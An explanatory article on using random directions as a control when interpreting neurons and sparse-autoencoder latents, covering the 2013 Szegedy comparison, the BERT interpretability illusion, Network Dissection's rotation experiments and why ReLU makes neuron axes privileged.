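# Random directions as a baseline for interpreting neurons and learned features

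## Neurons, directions and the purpose of a random comparison

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than rules a person wrote. Much of this work assigns meanings to parts of the network. A researcher picks one unit, called a neuron, collects the inputs that activate it most, and concludes that it detects dogs, French text, or the word "most". More recently, researchers have let algorithms pick the parts, which then tend to be directions, meaning weighted mixtures of many neurons. A random direction is a mixture whose weights are chosen at random. It serves as a baseline because researchers can check whether what they report about a chosen neuron or direction would also hold for a random one. The comparison goes back at least to 2013, when *Intriguing properties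 of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) found that random directions in image classifiers looked about as meaningful as single neurons.

### Activation space

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the output list is one neuron's activation on the current input. A layer of three neurons might produce (3, 0, 3) for a photograph of a dog and (4, 3, 0) for a photograph of a car, so each photograph corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image networks, calls the space of all possible combinations of neuron activations "activation space". This space has one axis per neuron, and together the axes form the neuron basis. The same geometry applies to real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

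A direction in this space is an arrow of length one. The first neuron is the direction (1, 0, 0). A mixture of all three might be v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), whose squared entries add up to one. An input's score on a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. On v, the dog scores 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the car scores 8/3 − 1 + 0, or about 1.7. On the first neuron, the dog scores 3 and the car scores 4. So the car is the top input for the neuron, and the dog is the top input for v. The calculation is the same for both because a neuron is a mixture with all its weight on one axis, which is why the random comparison takes so little compute.

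There is reason to expect the neuron axes to be special in some parts of a model but not in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture singles out its axes. The usual cause is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has such neurons in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token (a word or piece of a word) on its own. It also has a residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. No comparable step acts on the stream axis by axis, so one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different axes. A finding that single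 axes are no better than random directions would therefore be surprising in an MLP block but not in the residual stream.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often resist a single description. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the best-known explanation for them is superposition: the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, as directions that are not perpendicular. (A feature here is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. Nobody has a definition that satisfies everyone.)

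This is geometrically possible because, although a space with n axes holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. These directions interfere with each other, so when one feature is present, scores on the overlapping directions change as well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength t, its own direction scores t and the other two score −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which recovers the original feature values exactly. If all three features are present equally, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can tell this input from an empty one. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs,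 because sparse features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small trained networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were dense, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

None of this proves that polysemantic neurons in large models come from superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic. If two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to two neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and rotating the axes back separates the features without loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classifies superposition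 in large language models as a hypothesis.

It was nevertheless the motive for the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. If the features are not on the neuron axes, something has to find the directions they are on, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to do so in language models. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry, or latent, has two vectors. The encoder vector decides when the latent fires: the SAE takes its dot product with the activations x, adds a learned offset, and sets the result to zero if it is too small. The outcome is the latent's strength, z_j. The decoder vector d_j is what the latent then writes, and the reconstruction is the sum of what all active latents write (plus a constant offset,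 omitted here):

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training adjusts both sets of vectors to lower a loss with two terms, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. A direct count of active latents would be a more natural penalty, but as Barez and colleagues explain, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so training could not use the slope to reduce it. Designers usually hold each decoder vector at length one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every z_j and lengthen every d_j to match, which would lower the penalty without making the SAE any sparser. Several newer designs replace the penalty with a rule, such as keeping only the k strongest latents.

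Two numbers, L0 and explained variance, describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total variation of the activations around their mean, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means one no better than always guessing the mean. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents (32 per dimension) on the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 80 and 320.

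A low loss shows that the dictionary reconstructs activations accurately from a small number of entries. It does not show whether those entries correspond to anything a person would recognise or anything the model uses, which has to be tested separately.

### Steering, ablation and automated scoring

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The simplest form replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example with a latent whose decoder vector favours the word "hair". At a well-chosen strength, the model continued a neutral opening by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. It repeated "hair" over and over when the strength was set higher.

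Ablation removes a contribution instead of adding one. For a direction v of length one, the new activations are h − (v·h)v, which have a score of zero on v. Removing v from the dog photograph's activations above gives (1/3, 4/3, 1/3). Some researchers set the score to its average over many inputs instead of zero, and results under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

Automated interpretability scoring replaces the human reader with a language model. One model is given passages where a neuron or latent fires and writes a short description. A model then uses only the description to predict where the unit fires, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the method, applying it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and measuring the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Automatically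 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced scores that need less compute, including detection, in which a model identifies the passages that make the latent fire, and fuzzing, in which it judges whether the right words in a passage are marked.

### The logic of the control

All of these procedures give some result for any direction. Every direction has a list of top-scoring inputs, a language model will write a description of any list, and a large enough push along any direction changes the output. A result alone is therefore weak evidence about the direction. The control keeps the network, the inputs and the judging procedure fixed, and replaces only the direction with a random one. If the random direction does equally well, the result is no evidence that the chosen direction is special. It must come from something both directions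 share, whether the data, the layer as a whole, or a lenient judge.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of a missing control. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The then-standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that tracked the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper points out that many kinds of null comparison are easy to run on neural networks, and that each tests something different. Giving the whole network random weights tests whether a finding depends on training, while using a random direction in a trained network keeps everything the network learned and tests only the choice of direction.

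A demonstration from the same paper shows why the choice of null matters. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could distinguish positive from negative sentences about films more accurately than chance. A researcher who compared a trained model's accuracy only with chance would attribute any accuracy above chance to training, including the part that an untrained network can also achieve.

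A random baseline also has to go through the same procedure, including any fitting, as whatever it is compared with. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron descriptions on fresh sentences. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. The descriptions scored 0.56 for their own neurons and 0.00 for neurons picked at random. Huang and colleagues then replaced the single neuron with a fitted weighted sum of 16 neurons. Neurons with matching descriptions scored 0.73 and random ones scored 0.69. The advantage shrank from 0.56 to 0.04 because the fitting step could assemble the concept from almost any small group of neurons.

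A chosen direction that scores no better than a random one may still be meaningful, because a random direction mixes whatever the layer represents and may inherit some real meaning from it. Beating a random direction doesn't establish very much either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a null test of this kind a low bar, since many incompatible explanations of the same network may pass it.

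### Looking meaningful, being used, having a specific effect

Random directions can match chosen ones on one measure and do much worse on another, partly because the measures assess different properties. Top-example lists and automated scores assess whether a direction looks meaningful to a reader. They relate the direction to the input but don't show what the rest of the network does with it, a limit that OpenAI stated for its own method.

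Researchers have to intervene on a direction to find out whether the model uses it. They often train a probe instead, which is a simple classifier that reads some property off the activations. But as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and accuracy does not reveal which direction the model relies on, if any. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking a true-or-false probe into SAE latents. Ablating latents that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, not far above the 1% for random latents.

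A random comparison can also test whether changing a direction has a specific effect, rather than just any effect. Paulo and colleagues note that a strong enough intervention is trivial to describe, because it can force the model into one fixed output, so they compare interventions that shift the model's predictions by the same amount. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, compared steering with random vectors to steering with selected SAE latents. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random vectors had no consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents. Some random vectors pushed the text toward a theme, such as "burdens" or "simplification". The latents had passed a filter that the random vectors had not, so the gap would probably be smaller for SAE latents in general.

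A single latent's results can differ between tests as sharply as a whole method's. Arad and colleagues gave each latent an input score for how well the words its decoder vector favours match the words that make it fire, and an output score for how strongly it promotes those words in the output. A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0, while the "hair" latent scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output. Latents rarely scored high on both. Paulo and colleagues likewise found a slight negative correlation between how well a description predicted where a latent fires and how well the effect of intervening on it could be described.

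## The 2013 finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons

By 2013, researchers routinely interpreted a unit in an image network by looking at the images that activated it most. One example is *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which introduced the R-CNN object detector. The researchers scored about 10 million image regions on single units from the network's last convolutional layer, discarded overlapping regions, and printed the 16 that scored highest for each unit. Judging by these regions, one unit detected people and another detected text, while a third responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a more elaborate variant, which also shows which structures within each image patch stimulated the unit.

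Szegedy and colleagues questioned an assumption behind this routine. Inspecting units one at a time presupposes that the neuron basis is an especially good set of axes for finding meaning. To test this, they first wrote the routine as a formula. Let φ(x) be a layer's activations on image x, let I be a set of images that the network did not see in training, and let e_i be the axis of neuron i. The researcher inspects the images x′ that reach, or nearly reach, the highest dot product with that axis:

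$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

The test replaces e_i with a random vector v:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

If the neuron basis were special in the way the routine requires, the images found for random directions should have less in common than those found for neurons.

Szegedy and colleagues ran both searches on two networks. One was a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and I was the MNIST test set. The other was AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, with the ImageNet validation set as I. For each network they printed four rows of top images for neurons and four for random directions, and gave each row a caption naming what the neuron or direction was sensitive to:

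| Network | Captions for neurons | Captions for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | lower round stroke; upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | white, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

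Without the column headings, it would be hard to tell which captions belong to neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random one for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. They pointed to a parallel in word vectors, the lists of numbers that some language systems use to represent words. Directions between word vectors capture analogies, and rotating the whole space preserves them, so single coordinates are unlikely to mean much.

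The test supports the claim that neurons are not special better than the claim that meaning is spread over the space. If the rows are representative, top images do not single out neurons as special. But neurons and random directions could also look alike because top images are a poor way to tell them apart, so the test doesn't show that meaning is spread over the space.

### What the comparison left out

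The rows may not be representative, either. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the captions themselves, knowing which rows came from neurons, and used no blind raters. They did not score how coherent each row was. They also did not report how many directions they drew or how they chose which ones to show, so a reader cannot work out how often a random direction gives a coherent row. They looked only at the top images, and acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain how the layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

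The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised another problem in slides for a reading group in November 2014, which he later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. People are very good at finding something in common among unrelated objects. Shalizi cited a psychology experiment in which people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. He therefore asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of images picked at random. Without that third condition, a row of images might look coherent as much because of the reader as because of the network. Shalizi thought this weakened both the original practice and the critique of it.

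### Why a random direction has coherent top images

Even if the captions were fair and the random rows really were coherent, there is a fairly simple explanation that doesn't require the random direction to mean anything.

In an invented example, a layer has 4,096 axes, and 50,000 images fall into 1,000 tight clusters of 50 each, such as white flowers or dogs with brown heads. (ImageNet's validation set also has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, but real classes are not this tidy.) If we draw a random direction and score every cluster centre on it, the scores will look like 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) discusses the theorem behind this assumption, by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. Roughly, if many high-dimensional vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other, their scores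 on most directions are close to normally distributed, regardless of how the data are structured.

Some cluster has to come out on top. To see how far out it lands, one can use a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which approximates the expected largest of n normal draws, in standard deviations above the mean:

$$(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4 \approx 3.24 \quad \text{for } n = 1{,}000$$

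The second-highest cluster scores about 2.9 on average, and the third about 2.8. Suppose the images within each cluster scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. At these average positions, the ten best images of the leading cluster all score above 3.3, while the best image of the second cluster scores about 3.2. The top ten then all come from the leading cluster, and the researcher sees ten photographs of white flowers. If another draw puts the two leading clusters closer together, the top ten will include images from both, and the caption will need an "or", like one of the captions for random directions in the MNIST network.

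If the 50,000 images were scattered evenly in all directions instead of clustered, the top ten would score between about 3.5 and 4.2 on v but have nothing else in common. The cosine similarity between two of them (their dot product after scaling each to length one) would average less than 0.005, compared with about 0.99 within one of the tight clusters.

So coherent top images reflect how the data cluster in activation space. They appear on almost any direction, including the axes of neurons, so they are weak evidence about what a neuron represents. Szegedy and colleagues were right in one sense to attribute meaning to the space, since the clusters are a property of the whole layer. But a random direction whose top images are all white flowers just happens to score that cluster highest, and doesn't represent white flowers in any useful sense.

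Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, deliberately tested directions that point at clusters of activations. They grouped the activations of a 256-neuron layer with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each direction by the average visual similarity of its top five images, measured with a separate image network. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons and higher than directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder.

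Klindt and colleagues interpret the cluster directions' advantage over neurons as consistent with superposition, but the cluster explanation seems at least as good. A measure of how similar the top images are will, almost by construction, give higher scores to directions aimed at clusters. The cluster directions also score higher than neurons in untrained networks, which have not learned any features, so the advantage there must come from the images and the architecture.

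Clusters would make many directions look meaningful, but neurons could still look meaningful more often. *Feature Visualization* reports that, in its authors' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. The article describes this as broadly consistent with both the 2013 result and Network Dissection, a later study that found neurons interpretable more often than random directions. It gives no rates of its own. A caption states that the random directions shown were hand-picked for interpretability, so the pictures show that some random directions look meaningful but can't be used to estimate how many.

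Some of those pictures are harder to explain with clusters. The article shows photographs from the dataset and also synthetic images, made by adjusting pixels to raise the score on a random direction. A synthetic image does not belong to any cluster in the dataset, so if it looks like something recognisable, the direction may capture some of what the layer represents. The examples were hand-picked, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on this.

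### The same comparison with blind annotation

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, supplied much of what the 2013 comparison had lacked. They studied Google's language model BERT using 624,712 sentences from four datasets: one of Quora questions, two from Wikipedia, and one from online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a special marker at the start of the sentence.

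Their main example is neuron 221. In the Quora data, its top sentences asked what particular songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list alone would support a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions would be unrelated.

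To find out how common this was, two annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences contained a pattern. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction, and some were drawn at random, the condition Shalizi had asked for. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
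|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Shalizi's worry had some basis. In about half of the random sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern, even though the sentences had been chosen at random. The six annotators also differed in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. But their readiness to see patterns doesn't explain the difference between 14% and 80%. The top sentences had more in common than random ones, whether or not the direction was a neuron.

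The size of any difference between neurons and random directions is less certain. Shi and colleagues note that the study gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the intervals would be wide. A standard calculation from the counts gives a range compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a modest advantage for neurons, of the sort *Feature Visualization* describes.

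The change of meaning between datasets was widespread. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Their explanation is much like the illustration above. The datasets occupy regions of activation space different enough that a simple linear classifier can usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. Changing the dataset amounts to replacing the 1,000 clusters with others, so a different cluster ranks highest along the same direction, and the direction seems to stand for something new.

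Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the cluster explanation directly. If a pattern comes from a local cluster, the top sentences should be about as close to each other as each is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The researchers measured the overlap between these two distributions of similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). This supports the cluster explanation, but both numbers are low, so real top lists are probably much looser than the single tight cluster in the illustration.

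Real activations also differ from the illustration in that some inputs lie much farther out than others. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. In the illustration, a cluster centre of ordinary length scores above 3.24 on about 0.06% of random directions, but one twice as long does so on about 5%. A few distant inputs can therefore supply the top examples for many directions. These inputs did not fully explain the illusion in BERT, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1%, and even the most distant 10%.

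BERT's neurons may still carry some stable information. The researchers also sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In single datasets, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs had a steady trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none. The words most often involved were common ones such as "can" and "is". Someone reading only a neuron's top ten sentences would hardly notice such a trend, which is one reason later studies use scores that cover the whole range of activations. These rates are for neurons only, so they don't show whether random directions would do as well.

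The near-tie in BERT is also less surprising than the one in 2013. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean axes of the residual stream, where there was little reason to expect single axes to look more meaningful than random directions. AlexNet's hidden neurons each have their own ReLU, so we would learn much more about neurons from a tie there. The 2013 evidence for such a tie consists of eight captioned rows of photographs.

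## When neurons beat randomly rotated axes, and why

Eight rows of photographs were not enough to establish whether AlexNet's neurons are more meaningful than random directions. A stronger test would score every neuron and every random direction by the same fixed procedure, so that nobody has to choose which rows to print or how to caption them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a score and found that AlexNet's neurons did much better than randomly rotated axes.

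### Scoring a neuron against labelled images

The procedure needs images labelled by people. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections to make Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

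Each of these neurons belongs to a convolutional layer and applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a small grid of activations instead of a single number. For each neuron k, Bau and colleagues collected the activations at all positions in all the images and found the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed. They then enlarged each grid to the size of its image and marked every pixel where the enlarged grid reached T_k. The marked region, M_k(x), shows where in image x the neuron responds strongly. If the neuron detects lamps, this region should overlap with the pixels that people labelled "lamp".

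The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. If L_c(x) is the set of pixels in image x with label c, and vertical bars count pixels, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over images that have at least one label of the same kind as c, such as at least one object label if c is an object. The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counts as a detector for c if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, it gets the label of the highest-scoring one. Bau and colleagues measure a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its neurons detect, so ten neurons labeled "dog" add only one to the count.

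A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a concept covers 1% of all pixels. The neuron's marked region covers about 0.5%, and the neuron passes if roughly 12% of that region falls on the concept, compared with 1% by chance. Passing is good evidence of some link between the neuron and the concept, but a "lamp detector" may respond to other things in almost nine tenths of its marked region. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

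Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, the raters confirmed human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

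### Rotating the axes of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues set out two explanations for why single neurons look interpretable. The first is that interpretable concepts lie along most directions in activation space, so any axis would reveal one. They treated this as the default, citing Szegedy and colleagues. The second is that training aligns concepts with individual neurons. Rotating the axes should reduce the number of concepts that have detectors if the second explanation is right, but only change which concepts have them if the first is.

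The test used conv5 of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes on 2.4 million photographs from Places205. At each position, the layer produces a list f(x) of 256 activations. A random orthogonal matrix Q rotates this list, so each entry of Qf(x) is a random mixture of all 256 neurons. Q was made by filling a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then making its columns perpendicular and of length one. The mixtures went through the same procedure as the neurons, including a separate 0.5% threshold for each. The rotated axes had 80% fewer unique detectors than the neurons.

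The loss of detectors cannot come from a loss of information, because a rotation is reversible. If g is the rest of the network, the original output is g(f(x)). A network that receives the rotated activations r = Qf(x) can undo the rotation before doing anything else:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r), \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{\top}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The two networks give the same answer on every image, but at this layer one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. Bau and colleagues conclude that how well a network classifies does not determine how interpretable its neurons are.

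*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, confirmed that later layers can also learn to use rotated activations. The researchers froze a scene-classifying AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained everything above it from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet's objects. The number of detectors fell in both, so the result does not depend on a single rotation or on training with scene photographs. It fell further in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

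Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. In a plane, if Q turns the axes by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 turns them by 30. In 256 dimensions, Q combines turns in 128 separate planes, and Q^α makes the fraction α of each turn. The number of unique detectors fell as α grew, so the neuron axes had more unique detectors than both nearby axes and fully random ones.

Mixing neurons can destroy a detector. Suppose lamps cover 1% of positions and raise one neuron's activation by three standard deviations, and that its activation is otherwise normally distributed. About 85% of that neuron's marked region will be lamps. A random direction in 256 dimensions gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16 in magnitude. If the other neurons vary independently and by similar amounts, a lamp shifts the mixture by only 3/16 of a standard deviation. Lamps then make up about 2% of the mixture's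 marked region, below the 12% needed to count as a lamp detector.

By this calculation, rotation would remove almost every detector, but about a fifth remained. Real neurons do not vary independently. Some concepts raise the activations of many neurons at once, and a random mixture of neurons can detect such concepts.

### Concepts without a label, and the 2013 result

The procedure can only find concepts that are in Broden. A neuron that reliably detects something else scores badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, so a neuron for left legs gets no credit for telling left from right. Sometimes the label is roughly right but not the one a person would choose. The procedure labeled one fourth-layer neuron "crosswalk", while human annotators described it as detecting horizontal lines.

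These gaps affect both neurons and rotated axes, but perhaps not equally. Broden covers things that people have words for. If random mixtures tend to follow consistent visual patterns that have no name, the procedure would miss more patterns in them than in neurons. The raters assessed labels only for neurons, so their judgements do not rule this out. The 80% figure is therefore best read as a drop in alignment with common named concepts.

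This is one reason the result need not contradict the 2013 study. Another is that the studies looked at different parts of the activation range. Szegedy and colleagues inspected the few images with the highest activations, while IoU covers the top 0.5% of positions and also counts the labelled pixels that the neuron missed.

The illustration from the previous section, with 50,000 images in 1,000 tight clusters of 50, shows how much this can matter. Suppose 40 of the clusters are different dog breeds (2,000 images), and that we score whole images instead of pixels. A neuron that responds to dogs in general has 250 dogs in its top 0.5%, so its IoU is 250/2,000, or 0.125. A random direction has roughly five unrelated clusters in its top 0.5%. If one of these is a dog breed, the IoU for "dog" is 50/(2,000 + 250 − 50), or about 0.02, and the direction fails. Its ten best images may still all show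 that breed, in which case they would look at least as coherent as the neuron's.

The outcome also depends on how specific the labels are. If the label set included that breed, the random direction would score 50/250, or 0.2, and pass easily. So some of the neurons' advantage could come from people labeling broad categories, which span more than one cluster.

Zhou and colleagues found real cases of this kind when they compared the best neuron with the best random mixture for each of five concepts. The neuron usually had a higher IoU and more convincing top patches. For heads, however, the random mixture's top patches also looked highly consistent, and its lower IoU over the whole dataset was the only sign that it was a worse detector. Someone who saw only the patches, as in 2013, would have had little reason to prefer the neuron.

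### Why ReLU makes the axes matter

The rotation test shows that concepts tend to align with neurons in AlexNet, but it doesn't explain why. The most likely cause is the activation function. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, setting negative values to zero, so its effect depends on the choice of axes.

A two-dimensional example shows this. If R rotates points by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it moves x = (1, −1) to (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which R then moves to about (0.71, 0.71). The order matters, and later layers cannot always correct for it. In the original axes, ReLU turns x and a second point, (0, −2), into (1, 0) and (0, 0), so later layers can separate them. If the rotation comes first, the second point becomes (√2, −√2), and ReLU turns that into (√2, 0), the same output as for x, so later layers cannot separate the two points.

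In the AlexNet experiments, the rotation was applied where the rest of the network could undo it exactly. A rotation before a ReLU, however, changes which information passes through the ReLU.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations a later layer can correct for. They look for invertible matrices A that have a matching invertible matrix B such that, for every x,

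$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

If such a B exists, adjusting the next layer's weights can cancel it, and the network computes the same function as before. For ReLU, the matrices that qualify are exactly those of the form A = PD, where D multiplies each axis by a positive number and P puts the axes in a different order. Almost no rotations have this form. When A does, B = A. For example, swapping the entries of (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), and applying ReLU then gives (0, 1). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and swapping then gives (0, 1) too.

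By their theorem, the qualifying matrices are exactly the invertible ones that map the set of half-lines from the origin along the positive neuron axes onto itself. Conversely, if every qualifying matrix maps some finite set of half-lines from the origin onto itself, each half-line in that set must lie along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. One could therefore recover the neuron axes from the symmetries of ReLU alone. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies and no finite set of directions stands out. This makes the idea of a privileged basis precise.

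Godfrey and colleagues also tested a prediction of the theorem. They trained a small five-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then transformed the output of one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than random reordering and rescaling did. Zhou and colleagues had found that rotating activations that had already passed through ReLU barely reduced accuracy. The two experiments suggest that the network depends on its axes because of ReLU.

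Godfrey and colleagues also took pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other, using a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At all but one of the places they tried, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. So the neurons of separately trained networks correspond to a considerable degree, which would be very unlikely if training produced arbitrary axes. But with a connecting layer that could mix neurons freely, the joined network reached nearly full accuracy. The difference suggests that some of what the networks share is not represented by single neurons, which Godfrey and colleagues note would fit with polysemantic neurons.

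The theorem and these experiments show that the neuron axes differ from other directions, but not that concepts should lie on them. Godfrey and colleagues themselves say the theorem could only potentially justify studying single neurons. One plausible reason for the alignment is that a neuron with a ReLU can filter out weak evidence, because its learned offset sets a threshold below which everything becomes zero. If a network puts a lamp signal on one neuron, this cut-off can keep the signal clean without extra computation, but a signal spread across many neurons gets no cut-off of its own.

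### Removing the ReLU

If ReLU causes the alignment, rotating a layer without one should not reduce the number of detectors. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with the Network Dissection procedure on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total and a ReLU follows each addition. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU. The third was a pretrained ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. They measured how the share of axes that detect some concept changed as they increased the rotation.

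| Network | Activation function after the addition | Share of axes that detect a concept, as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | ReLU | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rises |

The AlexNet result also holds in the standard ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The earlier drop in unique detectors could have occurred because the rotated axes all detected the same few concepts. The ResNet-50 result rules out that explanation, because the share of axes that detect any concept fell too.

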